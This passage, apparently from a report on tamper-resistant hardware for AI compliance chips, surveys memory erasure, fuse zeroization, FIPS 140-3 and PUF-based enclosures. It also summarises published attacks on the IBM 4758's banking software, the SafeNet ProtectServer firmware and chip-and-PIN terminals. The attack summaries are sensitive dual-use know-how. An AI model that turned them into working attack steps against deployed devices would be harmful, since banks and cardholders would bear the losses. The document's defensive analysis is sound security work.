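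In 2018 experiments, Skorobogatov erased memory much faster by briefly driving the supply below zero volts instead of just to zero. Current then flows through diodes that are a by-product of each cell's construction, which drains the cell's high side almost immediately. A 5-microsecond pulse left the memory of every microcontroller he tested in a random state, and it worked equally well at low temperatures. Some secure chips have a dedicated input that wipes the memory within microseconds, but he notes that few such chips are available.

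The same idea was harmful in flash memory and the closely related EEPROM. When Skorobogatov applied the pulses just before a full-chip erase on three other microcontrollers, the main memory kept its data, but the erase still reset the security fuses that stopped outsiders from reading it. An attacker could therefore use the erase command to unlock the chip.

### Retention time in the timing condition

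Take the earlier drill example, in which detection took 2 milliseconds, the response 0.1 milliseconds and the drilling 5 seconds. Suppose the device keeps its key in the Toshiba chip from Skorobogatov's table and responds by grounding the supply. The retention time replaces the invented erasure time:

2 + 0.1 + 3,519 = 3,521.1 milliseconds

The device still wins, but its margin has fallen from a factor of nearly 2,000 to about 1.4. If the circuit only disconnects the supply, the total is about 13.1 seconds and the attacker wins. With the NEC chip grounded, the total is about 14 milliseconds. The attacker doesn't have to finish reading the memory within this time, because restoring its power stops the decay.

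The condition should use the longest time that any chip in any device could hold a recoverable key, at any age and at any temperature that doesn't trigger the alarm. Skorobogatov measured 3,519 milliseconds on a chip bought from a distributor. Another chip of the same type might hold a key longer, and the wear that Gutmann describes changes the threshold voltage, which affects retention.

The formula from Hoque and colleagues explains why cold matters, but it cannot provide that maximum without measurements that bound how leaky every cell is. Skorobogatov suspects that manufacturers do not control retention at all. He thought it usually impractical to test every device, and proposed measuring each chip's idle current instead. Idle current is only a rough guide, since one Hyundai chip in his tests drew slightly less than another but lost its data in about half the time.

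A theorem could state that if every cell drains within a given time, the key is unrecoverable afterwards. The evidence that every cell drains in that time would still be measurements on samples, plus a safety margin that engineers choose.

### Fuses and what FIPS 140-3 asks

A key stored in fuses survives a loss of power. One-time-programmable (OTP) memory stores data in tiny elements that a manufacturer can change once. OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification*, written for an open-source security chip, describes the change as permanent and irreversible. In fuse-based OTP, the only way to erase a key is to blow all the remaining fuses, so that every bit has the same value.

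*Tidying Up*, a post by ZeroRISC, a company that develops open-source security chips, explains why erasing fuse memory is difficult. Blowing fuses takes a lot of charge, so the chip must erase the memory one word at a time, and a small fraction of fuses may never blow. A power cut can also stop the process partway. ZeroRISC's design therefore blows a 64-bit marker for each section of the memory before clearing that section. If the power then fails, the processor will treat the section as erased and refuse to use it. The post suggests accepting the marker if, for instance, more than 90 per cent of its fuses have blown.

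An attacker learns little from fuses that fail to blow. If a 256-bit key has 128 unblown fuses and 10 per cent of them fail to blow during erasure, the attacker learns that about 13 bits were 0 and still has far too many keys to try. A half-finished erasure is more serious. The marker stops the chip's own processor from using the data, but the untouched fuses still hold it, and someone who opened the chip could examine them directly.

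Microchip's *Zeroization Flow* handles interrupted erasure with a flag that the device sets and then checks at every start-up. If the flag is still on, the device resumes erasing, checks the result and repeats until the check passes. It can then give the owner a certificate of erasure in reply to a fresh challenge. This works well when the owner is retiring a device, but a thief need not start it up normally, so the erasure may never resume.

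Erasing fuses is a poor tamper response because it needs power and a controller, and an attacker may have removed both. Erasing flash memory would have been a poor response for the 4758 for the same reason. A designer can instead keep the master key in battery-backed memory, or require a battery-backed secret in addition to the fuses. Some enclosures avoid storing the key at all.

FIPS 140-3 nevertheless covers zeroization of this kind of memory. According to ZeroRISC's summary, a device must overwrite secrets with zeros, ones or random data, treat the old values as inaccessible, erase checksums derived from them and tell the user when it finishes. Erasing the checksums matters because they can help an attacker correct a partly recovered key, as the DES parity bits did. The new edition also extends the rules to other unprotected security data, including public keys. This is relevant because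 an intruder might replace a controller's public key instead of stealing a private one.

According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, in September 2025 the agency removed a passage about procedural erasure from its guidance on the completion signal, because that method belongs to Level 1. In April 2026 it rewrote its definition of non-reconfigurable memory around whether a technology can be programmed only once, and expanded the evidence that makers must provide.

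ZeroRISC titled its results "Provable Zeroization", but its engineers tested a simulation of the circuit with random commands, memory sections and starting conditions, and measured coverage to check that the tests had reached the combinations they had listed. A formal proof could replace those tests for the control logic, but it would probably represent each fuse as either blown or unblown. Someone would still have to open real chips and examine them to find out whether a microscope can distinguish a fuse blown at the factory from one blown during erasure.

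## How keys were taken from certified and approved devices

Fast, complete erasure protects a key only if something triggers it. In three published attacks, researchers extracted secrets from certified or approved devices without the sensors triggering an erasure. The targets were the IBM 4758, an HSM rated one level lower, and two models of the terminals shoppers use to enter their PINs.

### Permitted commands on the IBM 4758

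Most owners of a 4758 ran a banking program called the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), which IBM supplied free with the card. The CCA runs in layer 3, above the operating system. A bank's computer sends it commands, for example to create a key, check a PIN or re-encrypt a key for another bank. The CCA keeps the bank's keys encrypted under the card's master key, and no command is supposed to release any of them in readable form.

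Mike Bond found flaws in the CCA that let an insider extract keys by combining permitted commands, but his first version of the attack was only theoretical. It needed three sessions of unauthorised access, with a week to a month of computing between them, which would have given a bank plenty of time to notice. *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes how Clayton and Bond cut this to a single session and, in 2001, carried out the whole attack twice on a 4758 in a simulated bank.

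One weakness was in how banks share their most sensitive keys. They split each key into three parts, which separate couriers carry and three officers enter, so that nobody knows the whole key. But any one officer could alter their own part and so change the finished key in a known way, just as someone who secretly adds 5 to a total knows it is now 5 higher without knowing the total. An insider could use this to make a large family of related keys, and finding any one of them revealed the rest.

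The CCA also failed to tie the two halves of a key together. Its strong keys were 112-bit keys for triple DES, which applies the DES cipher three times, and each was made of two 56-bit halves. An attacker could assemble a full-strength key from halves that were each no stronger than a single DES key. Finding the two halves separately takes at most 2^57 guesses, while finding a whole 112-bit key could take 2^112.

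Even a 56-bit key was hard to find on a small budget. Clayton and Bond used a $995 circuit board that tested 33 million keys a second, and trying every DES key on it would have taken about 69 years. They searched for up to 16,384 keys at once, since finding any one of them was enough. This cut the average search to 69 years divided by 16,384, or about 37 hours. The attack needed two such searches, which together took 27 hours the first time the attack was run and 32 hours the second. An ordinary PC of the time would have needed about 20 days for each search.

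The access itself was much shorter. Clayton and Bond describe a single 10-minute session, while their website announcing the attack, the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, allows about 20 minutes. They had aimed for less than half an hour so that an insider could finish during a lunch break. The insider needed permission to combine key parts, or the password of someone who had it. Perhaps three or four people in a bank would have that permission.

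### What the insider could steal

The attack obtained every key that the CCA was allowed to export. Some of these keys protect the lines to cash machines, and a thief who had them could collect card numbers or instruct a machine to dispense cash. Others protect the keys that banks send each other.

The most damaging key to lose was the PIN derivation key. According to the University of Cambridge site, most banks encrypted each account number under this key, kept the first four characters of the result and turned any letters into digits. A result beginning with F32C, for example, gave the PIN 5322. Anyone with the key could calculate the PIN for any account from the number on the front of the card. Asking customers to choose new PINs would not have helped, because the bank stored a chosen PIN only as its difference from the calculated one, and did not keep those differences secret. The bank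 would have had to replace the cards of tens of thousands of customers.

The bank would probably have discovered the theft late. Clayton and Bond point out that banks watch their main computers closely, because someone who changes a balance leaves accounts that do not add up. Copying keys leaves the accounts unchanged. The data that leaves a security module is encrypted, so the people who design the audits may not see why they should record who asked for it. The first sign might have been customers complaining of withdrawals they had not made.

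IBM's Arnold (2002) told a security mailing list in February 2002 that no attacks on a 4758 using the method had been reported. That is some reassurance, but a theft of this kind could easily have gone unreported because nobody knew how it had happened.

### IBM's answer, and which layers it concerned

IBM first responded in November 2001 that the method would be infeasible in realistic systems, because it assumed that a trusted insider could run programs of their choice and copy data out, and standard banking practice was meant to prevent both. On the University of Cambridge site, Clayton and Bond summarised this as relying on the locks on the door of the room. This was a weak answer for the 4758 in particular, because a secure coprocessor is supposed to defeat an attacker who controls the room.

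IBM also stated that the attack left the card's Level 3 and Level 4 certification unaffected, and Clayton and Bond agreed. NIST had certified only the layers beneath the CCA, and nobody had validated the CCA itself. Clayton and Bond were still impressed by the hardware, but in the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001), they complained that marketing based on the FIPS rating hid this gap, and that only a very knowledgeable buyer would understand what they had and had not bought.

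The UK banks' trade body, APACS, replied that banks now chose PINs at random, but this dealt with only one of the kinds of key at risk. When the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked several high-street banks, some said they did not use the equipment and others refused to comment.

IBM released a corrected CCA in February 2002. The main change stopped the officer who checks a finished key from altering it. The new version also let customers who wanted to upgrade for other reasons switch the corrections off, so a bank using it was not necessarily protected.

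The three-part claim about tampering could have been true of the 4758 throughout this attack. Nobody cut the membrane or took the device outside its safe temperature range, so nothing triggered the alarm circuit to erase the keys. The attack class for a tamper sensor covers only physical actions, so it excludes sending a permitted command.

### Could a proof have caught it?

A designer could write down the property that the CCA lacked, for instance that no sequence of commands lets one officer learn a key. The designer could then represent the commands as events in a formal model, like those IBM used for the loading code. Trying to prove the property might have exposed the flaw in how officers entered keys.

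Such a proof would need to model the encryption realistically. The simplest models treat every cipher as unbreakable, so a key stays secret unless a command reveals it. Clayton and Bond's attack worked because a 56-bit key is breakable and having thousands of targets makes the search thousands of times faster. A model that left this out would have missed part of the attack even if it included every command.

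A proof about the specification would also have missed a mistake that IBM found while studying the attack. The CCA's specification prohibited exporting a strong key protected by a weak one, but the code did not enforce the rule. Clayton and Bond had designed one stage of the attack to get around the rule, so that stage was unnecessary. They expected later attackers to combine errors in specifications with errors in code, and thought the analysis methods of the time were unlikely to find such combinations.

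Customers' demands also make a command set hard to keep secure. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson attributes most of the CCA's flaws to the need to stay compatible with older equipment, and writes that most other security modules were worse. Visa sometimes required new operations for its payment network, which could introduce the same weakness into every maker's modules at once. Some makers responded by giving their HSMs a small internal set of commands, which they try to keep clean, and a larger external set for the customer's industry. Many banks put other access controls in front of the module, and specialist firms sell firewalls that filter the commands sent to it.

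### Corrupted messages to a Level 3 module

Modules from different makers often accept commands in a standard form called PKCS #11. The standard defines about 70 functions, and the module that two researchers at the French company Ledger studied offered about 250 mechanisms (ways of encrypting, signing or deriving keys) to use with them. An attacker can try any of these functions and mechanisms, and some of the standard ones have weak designs.

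In 2015, the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini showed that a logged-in user could extract keys from SafeNet's Luna modules using two standard mechanisms that made short keys out of a long one. Short keys can be guessed. Guessing a 256-bit key in sixteen 16-bit pieces takes about a million tries instead of 10^77. A conference paper had described the same kind of attack twelve years earlier. SafeNet responded by turning the weak mechanisms off by default.

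Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, from Ledger's Donjon security team, looked instead for programming mistakes in one maker's firmware, the software built into the device. *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!* (2019) reports that they took full control of an HSM without having a password for it. They did not name the model because they didn't want to single out one maker. Gemalto identified it as the SafeNet ProtectServer, sold as a card (PSI-E2) and as a network appliance containing the card (PSE2). Two days later, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, CERT-EU, circulated a memo on the case, *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019).

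The device had a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 rating. NIST's *Certificate #3564* gives the PSI-E2 the same overall level, but it is dated 15 November 2019, five months after Gemalto's statement. The rating that Bédrune and Campana cite therefore presumably came from an earlier certificate. Certificate #3564 is now on the historical list because NIST changed its rules for exchanging keys.

The card's physical protection followed the usual design. Epoxy covered the components, and the card encrypted its sensitive data under one key before writing it to flash memory. It kept that key in a separate memory. If its sensors detected that someone had opened or moved the card, it would erase that memory, leaving a thief with only encrypted data.

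The software was much weaker. The card ran a 2009 version of Linux in which every process had full privileges, and it lacked the common defences that make memory errors harder to exploit. A single key protected the secrets of all the module's users and did not depend on their passwords. Anyone who could run code anywhere on the card could therefore reach every user's keys.

Bédrune and Campana used fuzzing to find a way in, with a program that sent the device large numbers of slightly corrupted messages and looked for crashes. The maker let customers add their own code to the module, and the researchers used this feature to install tools for watching what went wrong inside. They needed administrator rights for this, but not to exploit the flaw they found. An attacker who controlled the server the card was plugged into could use it without a password for the card. That attacker could be a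 dishonest data-centre employee or someone who had hacked into the server.

Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), a summary of Bédrune and Campana's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports 14 vulnerabilities. The search took a few weeks. The researchers did not estimate the cost of the attack, but an attacker would need an HSM to practise on, and the talk's slides quote prices from $9,500 to $29,500 for three unnamed models.

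They obtained every secret on the card, including the encryption keys and the administrators' passwords. They also found that the card checked whether a trusted certificate had signed a firmware update, but not whether that certificate belonged to the maker. An intruder who had gained control could therefore replace the firmware with their own version, which would survive later updates.

### Repairs, and what erasure could not repair

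Gemalto corrected the flaws quickly. Bédrune and Campana write that the corrections they checked were always sufficient, but also that the new firmware check was only a partial fix, because someone could still reinstall an older, vulnerable version. CERT-EU considered it plausible that HSMs in critical infrastructure already contained similar hidden changes.

Whether the attack works remotely is also less certain than some accounts suggest. Ledger describes a remote attacker, but the researchers tested only the card, from a program on its host computer. They suggested investigating whether the network versions were vulnerable remotely. Gemalto's statement named both products, so they probably shared the faulty code.

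As with the 4758, the sensors had nothing to detect. The card's memory could erase the storage key, but the card's processor had to read that key to work, and the attackers controlled the processor. Faster erasure or a finer membrane would not have stopped the attack.

The 4758's ratchet would have kept a hostile program from installing itself permanently the way Bédrune and Campana's did. But the program could still have used or copied the keys of the application it had taken over.

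Erasing the keys after such an attack would not make the module trustworthy again. Ledger's summary describes changing the random-number generator so that the attacker can predict every key it produces. If the owner discovered the theft, erased everything and generated new keys on the same card, the attacker could predict those too. IBM avoids a similar problem by refusing to revive erased cards.

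CERT-EU concluded from the case that validation against a well-known standard is not enough to show that an HSM is secure. Anderson reports that during the decade of consultation before FIPS 140-3, critics similarly objected that FIPS 140 did not cover memory errors of this kind or attacks through the command set. Ledger, which relies on HSMs for some of its own products, held that the findings concerned one implementation and did not call the HSM model into question. That is fair as far as the physical design goes. Bédrune and Campana added a filter to the module that rejects most dangerous requests before they reach the faulty code, which blocked most of the flaws they had found.

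A designer of proof-checking AI chips could take the same idea further by making the command set tiny. A chip that accepts only a program with a proof, or a signed permission, handles far fewer kinds of message than a module with 250 mechanisms. At that size, it is realistic to formally verify the code that reads the messages, which could rule out memory errors like those Bédrune and Campana found. The part of the chip that trains models would need a much larger interface, so the designer would also have to prove that nothing sent through it can reach the checker.

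### Payment terminals with a signal outside the alarm

In chip-and-PIN payments, a customer puts a bank card into a terminal and types a PIN. In 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson showed in *Thinking Inside the Box* that two certified and widely used terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme (by then a VeriFone product), protected neither the card's details nor the PIN.

Both models were approved under Visa's scheme for PIN entry devices, and the Ingenico had also been evaluated under Common Criteria. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson write in their summary, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, that a criminal with basic technical skills could record the information and make a fake card that worked in cash machines abroad and in some in the UK.

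The attack worked because the card and terminal exchanged data without encryption, including the card's details and the PIN, which the terminal sent to the card for checking. The terminal had switches to detect someone opening the case, but they did not effectively protect the wiring that carried this data. An attacker could reach the wiring without setting off a switch and leave a recording device in place while customers paid as usual.

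ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* quotes the researchers' estimate that an attack which "should have required $25,000" needed only a few cheap everyday items. With some practice, attaching them took minutes.

The first statement of the three-part claim failed here, because the attack was physical and no sensor detected it. The detection time in the timing condition was therefore unlimited, so the speed of the alarm circuit and the eraser did not matter. The terminal's designers had put the boundary in the wrong place, because the sensors guarded the inside of the case but did not properly cover a connection that also carried the secrets a thief wanted.

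Erasure would have been of limited use even if the alarm had worked. The terminal can erase its own keys but not a PIN that somebody has already recorded. The key hierarchy also does not apply to the PIN, because the PIN is the customer's secret rather than the terminal's. Encrypting the exchange would have been a better defence, since a recording would then have contained only ciphertext.

Drimer and colleagues found that the individual protections mostly worked as designed, and that the failure came from how the cryptography, the physical barrier and the rules for handling terminals fitted together. A proof made in separate pieces could miss this kind of failure. One team could correctly prove that opening the case always trips the switch, and another that the encryption of the link to the bank is sound, but a thief could still record the PIN from a wire that neither model included.

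### Evaluators who could not be named

Drimer and colleagues criticised the evaluation as strongly as the terminals. Their summary describes significant failings in the evaluation system, and *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009), their magazine version, attributes the ease of the attack to both the terminals' design and the processes used to certify them.

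The researchers notified the makers and authorities in November 2007. In February 2008 they asked APACS, Visa, the two manufacturers and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, how the terminals had passed evaluation. Ingenico did not reply, according to the University of Cambridge.

VeriFone (2008) answered that the Dione terminal had met the Visa specification in force at the time. It would not name the laboratory or release the report because a non-disclosure agreement covered both. The researchers asked why such reports were secret when the results affected customers, and VeriFone replied that the reports contained detailed proprietary design documents. When the researchers asked whether the laboratory had noticed the weaknesses, VeriFone only repeated that the terminal had passed.

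APACS also declined to name the laboratories, though it confirmed that approved ones had evaluated both devices. It explained that each developer chooses a laboratory from the approved list and contracts with it. This gives laboratories a reason to be lenient, because a developer who expects a hard test can choose another laboratory. Public reports would partly counteract this, since outsiders could see what each laboratory had tried. The public had much more information about the 4758, because IBM's engineers had published papers on its design and validation, and NIST's certificates identified the software layers they covered.

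The $25,000 figure, like the point scores for attack potential, covers only the attacks that evaluators think of, so one inexpensive method they overlooked is enough to make it false.

Criminals were interested in the same terminals. The Register (2008) reported in August that the security firm PrevX had found an underground forum where someone asked how to copy card data from Ingenico and Dione machines. Another user offered to teach people how to defeat the anti-tampering protection on older terminals. An APACS spokeswoman advised retailers to install the latest models where possible, but said devices could never be tamper-proof, only tamper-resistant.

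### The public record on Level 4 hardware

None of these attacks defeated the physical protection of a Level 4 module. Anderson, whose group had failed to break the 4758's hardware, writes that the attacks he had seen on high-end modules exploited logical flaws. Besides the CCA and ProtectServer cases, he cites the Luna CA3, made by Chrysalis-ITS. Bond, Daniel Cvrček and Steven Murdoch found code in that module that let someone without a password add their own key and use it to authorise the export of live keys.

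Anderson writes that the best modules in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack. In his view, they fail only when people run insecure software on them or connect them to users through insecure devices. The CCA is an example of such software, and a payment terminal that leaks PINs is an example of such a device.

Devices with weaker physical protection have a much worse record. Many smart-card chips have a fine mesh of conductors on their surface and overwrite their keys if they find a break in it. But the chip checks the mesh only when it has power, and the card has no battery. Anderson describes an unpowered mesh as straightforward to defeat with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and repairs circuits at nanometre scale and rents for about a hundred dollars an hour. Battery-powered devices can be vulnerable too. In 2018, Skorobogatov exposed the working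 chip of one, the Vasco Digipass 270. Anderson took this as confirmation that a skilled laboratory can attack live circuits protected by wires in epoxy, the approach IBM had used in its µABYSS prototype.

These cases support IBM's decisions to keep the 4758's sensors on at all times and to make its conductors hard to find. They also show that a buyer cannot tell from the word "tamper-responding" whether a device has a membrane like the 4758's or loops of wire that a laboratory can work around.

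IBM's engineers had sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders, and funded organisations with teams of specialists and the best tools. IBM designed the 4758 to stop the funded organisations. Anderson thinks these categories are out of date, because outsiders can now rent equipment that only funded organisations used to own.

One reason for caution about the record is that few people have tried to take keys from these devices. According to Ledger's summary, HSMs are expensive and usually sit in secure rooms, so independent teams seldom examine them and almost no independent information exists. Physical attacks are especially expensive to research because each failed attempt destroys a module. The 4758 cost about $4,000, so the 30 cards in the earlier drilling example would cost $120,000, and the 3,000 needed for greater confidence $12 million.

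Those with the most resources to break into a Level 4 module may have the least reason to publish an attack. An intelligence agency that could open one would want its targets to keep using them, and a laboratory that found a way in during an evaluation would be bound to secrecy by its contract with the maker. Such a secret could be very valuable, since some Level 4 modules hold the keys at the root of the internet's signed address system.

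Attackers also choose the easiest route. Someone who can get a bank's keys with a $995 board and a lunch break, or with a few weeks of looking for programming mistakes, has no reason to spend years learning to cut through a membrane. The lack of known physical attacks on the 4758 therefore shows that its barrier was not the easiest part to attack, but not that it would survive a determined effort. If provably compliant hardware closed the software routes with proofs, its membrane and sensors would face attackers who had an easier way into the 4758.

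## Enclosures whose own structure supplies the key

The 4758 needs its batteries for as long as it holds keys, but batteries add weight and limit the temperatures a device can tolerate. Another kind of enclosure needs no batteries because it never stores the master key. Each time the device starts, it measures tiny irregularities in its own wrapping and calculates the key from them. Drilling through the wrapping, even while the device is off, changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the key.

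Engineers call such a wrapping a physical unclonable function (PUF), because it turns random manufacturing variation into a fingerprint that nobody can reproduce on purpose. Researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, worked on two versions. B-TREPID (2018) is a foil of 18.5 by 9 centimetres that wraps around a casing with the circuit board inside. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes a cover 14 centimetres square that fits over one side of a board, with a second cover for the other side. The team made it with ordinary flexible-circuit technology, so customers would not depend on one specialist supplier for the membrane. They aimed for protection comparable to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, one level below the 4758.

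### Measuring the wrapping

The cover contains two layers of 16 copper electrodes each, separated by 12 micrometres of plastic. Each electrode is a track 0.1 millimetres wide that winds back and forth, with gaps of the same width. Wherever an upper track crosses a lower one, the two form a tiny capacitor. Each of the 256 pairings of an upper and a lower electrode has about 1,800 crossings, which together behave like one larger capacitor. Etching leaves the edges and surfaces of the tracks slightly uneven, so no two covers have exactly the same capacitances. Grounded copper sheets on both sides keep out interference.

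Each pairing has a capacitance of about 50 picofarads, but the useful random variation is at most about 0.13 picofarads, or less than 0.3 per cent. The circuit therefore measures differences between capacitances. It sends a sine wave into one upper electrode and an inverted copy into its neighbour, then measures the current that reaches a lower electrode. The two currents would cancel if the capacitances were equal, so capacitances of 50.00 and 50.03 picofarads leave a small current proportional to the 0.03 picofarad difference. Eight pairs of upper electrodes and 16 lower ones give 128 differences.

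At start-up, the device measures all 128 differences ten times and averages the results, which takes about 0.4 seconds and cuts the noise to less than a third. It then takes each group of 16 differences that share a pair of upper electrodes and subtracts the group's average from each of them. This removes shifts that affect the whole group, such as those from uneven copper thickness or a change in temperature.

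### From readings to a key

A cryptographic key has to be exactly right, but measurements vary slightly each time. The device handles small errors by quantization, dividing the scale into intervals and keeping only the number of the interval each measurement falls in. Immler and colleagues express each difference on a scale from −10,000 to 10,000 points and use intervals 500 points wide.

Suppose a difference measures 1,230 in the factory. It falls in the interval from 1,000 to 1,500, whose centre is 1,250, so the device stores a correction of +20. If the same difference later measures 1,400, the device adds 20 to get 1,420, which is still in the same interval. Any error of less than 250 points leaves the result unchanged. The correction reveals very little, because a value in any of the 40 intervals could be 20 points below its centre.

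Bigger errors need an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to repair some wrong values. Garb and colleagues chose a method called fuzzy commitment. This is how it works with a secret of one digit from 0 to 7 and a very simple code that writes the digit three times:

1. In the factory, a random-number generator picks the secret, say 5, and the code turns it into 5, 5, 5.
2. The device measures three values from its wrapping, say 2, 7, 1. It adds them to the code, starting again at 0 after 7, and stores the sums 7, 4, 6.
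3. At the next start-up, noise has shifted one value, and the device measures 2, 6, 1. Subtracting these from the sums gives 5, 6, 5.
4. The majority is 5, so the device has recovered the secret.

The sums can be stored in ordinary flash memory. If all wrapping values are equally likely, someone who reads 7, 4, 6 without the wrapping learns nothing about the secret, because every digit from 0 to 7 is consistent with some set of wrapping values. A real device uses a much longer secret and a better code that spreads it over all 128 differences. The secret is at the top of the key hierarchy, and if it fails to decrypt the keys below it, the device treats the failure as tampering.

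While the device is off, drilling into the enclosure destroys the key, so the device doesn't have to erase the key before an intruder reaches it. The three-part claim then reduces to the single claim that every attack in the class damages the wrapping so badly that nobody can work out the key from what remains.

Once the device is running, the key is in its memory, and the device must again be able to erase it before an attacker can read it. The device therefore keeps checking the electrodes for breaks and short circuits and remeasuring the capacitances. It erases its secrets if a capacitance drifts too far from its start-up reading or changes too much from one measurement to the next. It also sends a steady "heartbeat" signal to the computer it protects, which erases its own secrets if the signal stops.

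### Drilling through the cover

Immler and colleagues limited their attack class to holes at least 0.3 millimetres wide. A hole that wide severs a track in each layer, because a track, a gap and the next track together measure 0.3 millimetres. Confidential test requirements for payment terminals imply about the same minimum hole size. Narrower drills exist, but a fine drill can cut only to about 15 times its width. Even a 0.3-millimetre drill would therefore reach only about 4.5 millimetres, and the circuit board is 7.4 millimetres below the cover's surface.

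They then attacked covers with a rotary tool, switching off the check for broken tracks so that they could see how the key itself would fare:

| Attack | Effect on the 128 differences |
|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole near the start of an upper electrode | All but one changed interval |
| 0.3 mm hole in the middle of an upper electrode | 47 changed interval |
| Two 0.3 mm holes | Almost all unusable |
| 0.33 mm hole through two neighbouring lower electrodes | Severe shifts throughout |
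| First hole widened to 0.33 mm, cutting both electrodes of a pair | Smaller shifts, but still obvious |
| 5 mm hole, cut tracks reconnected with fine copper wire | 18 changed interval |
| 0.3 mm hole, cut tracks reconnected | 8 changed interval |

The five attacks without repairs would all have failed. Even in the best case for the attacker, a hole changes all 16 differences in one group and one in each of the other seven groups, or 23 in total. Immler and colleagues calculate that each difference adds at least 3.46 bits to what the attacker must guess, for a total of about 80 bits.

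Repairs changed the result. With 18 differences missing, the attacker has to guess about 62 bits, and 10,000 computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need about five days. With 8 missing, only about 28 bits remain, and one of those computers would need less than a second. This assumes the attacker can read all the other differences through the hole, and Immler and colleagues doubt that a single 0.3-millimetre hole would be enough. They had also made the 5-millimetre attack easier than it would be in practice by reconnecting the lower electrodes before mounting the cover and leaving out the heatsink above the chip.

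Both repaired covers would still have triggered an alarm, because the device also measures the full capacitance of each pairing, and those readings had changed noticeably. But an attacker who reaches the chip might disable an alarm, whereas no change to the chip can restore information that the drill destroyed. Immler and colleagues think the chip is hard to reach without further damaging the cover. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about the attacker's skill and tools.

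An attacker might also try to read the wrapping without touching it. Immler and colleagues could see a cover's tracks through its solid copper shield with an X-ray scanner made for inspecting circuit boards. They could not work out any capacitances from the images, because each depends on tiny irregularities at 1,800 crossings and the measurement errors would add up. A sharper scanner could make this possible, and the attack would leave no damage for the device to detect.

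### Tolerating heat without tolerating holes

The three-digit code above repaired one wrong value without any information about what had caused the error, so an attacker who destroys one of the three values and reads the other two also recovers the 5. The code can correct any error for an attacker that it can correct for the owner.

Garb and colleagues compared the changes caused by temperature with those caused by drilling, using measurements of the 2019 covers. Between −20 °C and 60 °C, most differences stayed within 700 points of their values at 20 °C, but some moved by as much as 1,500. Each interval extends only 250 points either side of its centre, so heat can move many values into the wrong interval. An error-correcting code strong enough to repair all of these errors could also repair some drilling damage. A weaker code would allow smaller holes to be detected, but would lock out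 the owner when the device is hot.

Heat shifts many values slightly, while a hole shifts particular groups of values a lot. One proposed code therefore corrects only shifts into a neighbouring interval. This works well against an unrepaired hole, which can shift a value by several thousand points, but less well against an attacker who reconnects the tracks, because the remaining shifts are smaller.

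Reliability limits how strict the designer can be. Designers typically want the device to fail to rebuild its key no more than once in a million or once in a billion start-ups. An operator starting 100,000 devices a day would lose about one every ten days at the first rate and about one every 27 years at the second.

Ageing is harder to handle than temperature, because a device can measure its temperature and adjust for it but has no comparable way to measure ten years of slow change in plastic and copper. Garb and colleagues modelled only temperature and measurement noise. Their method allows a second enrolment, for example after transport, in which the device measures its wrapping again and stores new sums. Regular enrolment could keep up with ageing, but each one accepts the wrapping's present condition as normal, so somebody must first establish that nobody has drilled it. IBM ran into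 a similar problem when it considered reviving erased cards.

### A bound on what the attacker can learn

The owner's advantage is that an intact wrapping gives better readings than a damaged one. In 1975, Aaron Wyner proved a theorem about a similar situation, in which a sender transmits a message to a receiver while a wiretapper picks up a noisier copy. With the right code, the receiver can recover the message almost perfectly while the wiretapper learns almost nothing, even if the sender and receiver share no secret beforehand. For the enclosure, the sender is the device in the factory, the receiver is the same device years later, and the wiretapper is an intruder measuring the damaged wrapping.

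The simplest version treats each measured value, or cell, as one random bit. Suppose that the intact device reads each bit wrongly with probability p, the attacker does so with a higher probability q, and errors in different cells are independent. The longest key that the wrapping can protect, in bits per cell, is then

h(q) − h(p), where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

The function h, called binary entropy, measures how uncertain a bit remains after a reading that is wrong with probability x. It ranges from 0 for a perfect reading to 1 for a reading no better than a coin toss.

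If an intact device has 5 per cent errors and an attacker has 20 per cent, each cell gives the device 1 − h(0.05) ≈ 0.714 bits of information and the attacker 1 − h(0.20) ≈ 0.278 bits. The difference is about 0.436 bits per cell, so a 128-bit key needs about 294 cells.

Those 294 cells could carry about 210 bits to the intact device, and the attacker could learn up to about 82 bits from them. The designer therefore encodes the 128-bit key together with 82 random bits, using a code that limits what the attacker learns to the random bits. Ordinary error correction omits these random bits, so it can help an attacker recover the key.

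The theorem would hold however much computing power the attacker had, but it depends heavily on the error rates of the device and the attacker. If the attacker repairs some of the damage and lowers their error rate to 10 per cent, the same 294 cells protect only about 54 bits. If heat raises the device's error rate to 10 per cent while the attacker's stays at 20, a 128-bit key needs about 506 cells instead of 294.

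The 20 per cent also has to come from damage. If it came from an imprecise instrument, the attacker could measure each cell a hundred times and average the results to remove most of the errors. The example therefore assumes that repeating a measurement does not help, and that the attacker has no better way of reading a cell.

### Choosing a code for 128 values

Garb and colleagues applied the wiretap idea to the real cover, with 128 values and more than two possible results for each. They used polar codes, which combine the values so that some positions in the message become easy to decode and others nearly impossible. They simulated 100,000 measurements, with noise, heat and drilling damage based on the data from real covers. They then sorted the 128 positions into three groups:

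- Positions that even the intact device would often get wrong hold a fixed value.
- Positions that both the device and the attacker can read hold random filler.
- Positions that only the device can read reliably hold the secret.

With eight intervals, the intact device can read 102 positions, which carry 306 bits. The attacker can read 22 of those positions and needs about 2^100 guesses for the rest. In the simulation at 20 °C, the device recovered the wrong secret between one and four times in a million, depending on the decoding method.

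There is a trade-off between security and reliability here too. If the designer accepts positions that the intact device gets wrong up to one time in 100, the attacker must guess 158 bits instead of 100, but the device would often fail to start. Using 32 intervals instead of 8 extracts more information from each value, but at a similar reliability it leaves the attacker only 57 bits to guess.

The design works between 5 °C and 35 °C, which suits a server room. A device without a battery can get much colder during delivery without losing anything, because it takes no measurements until someone switches it on.

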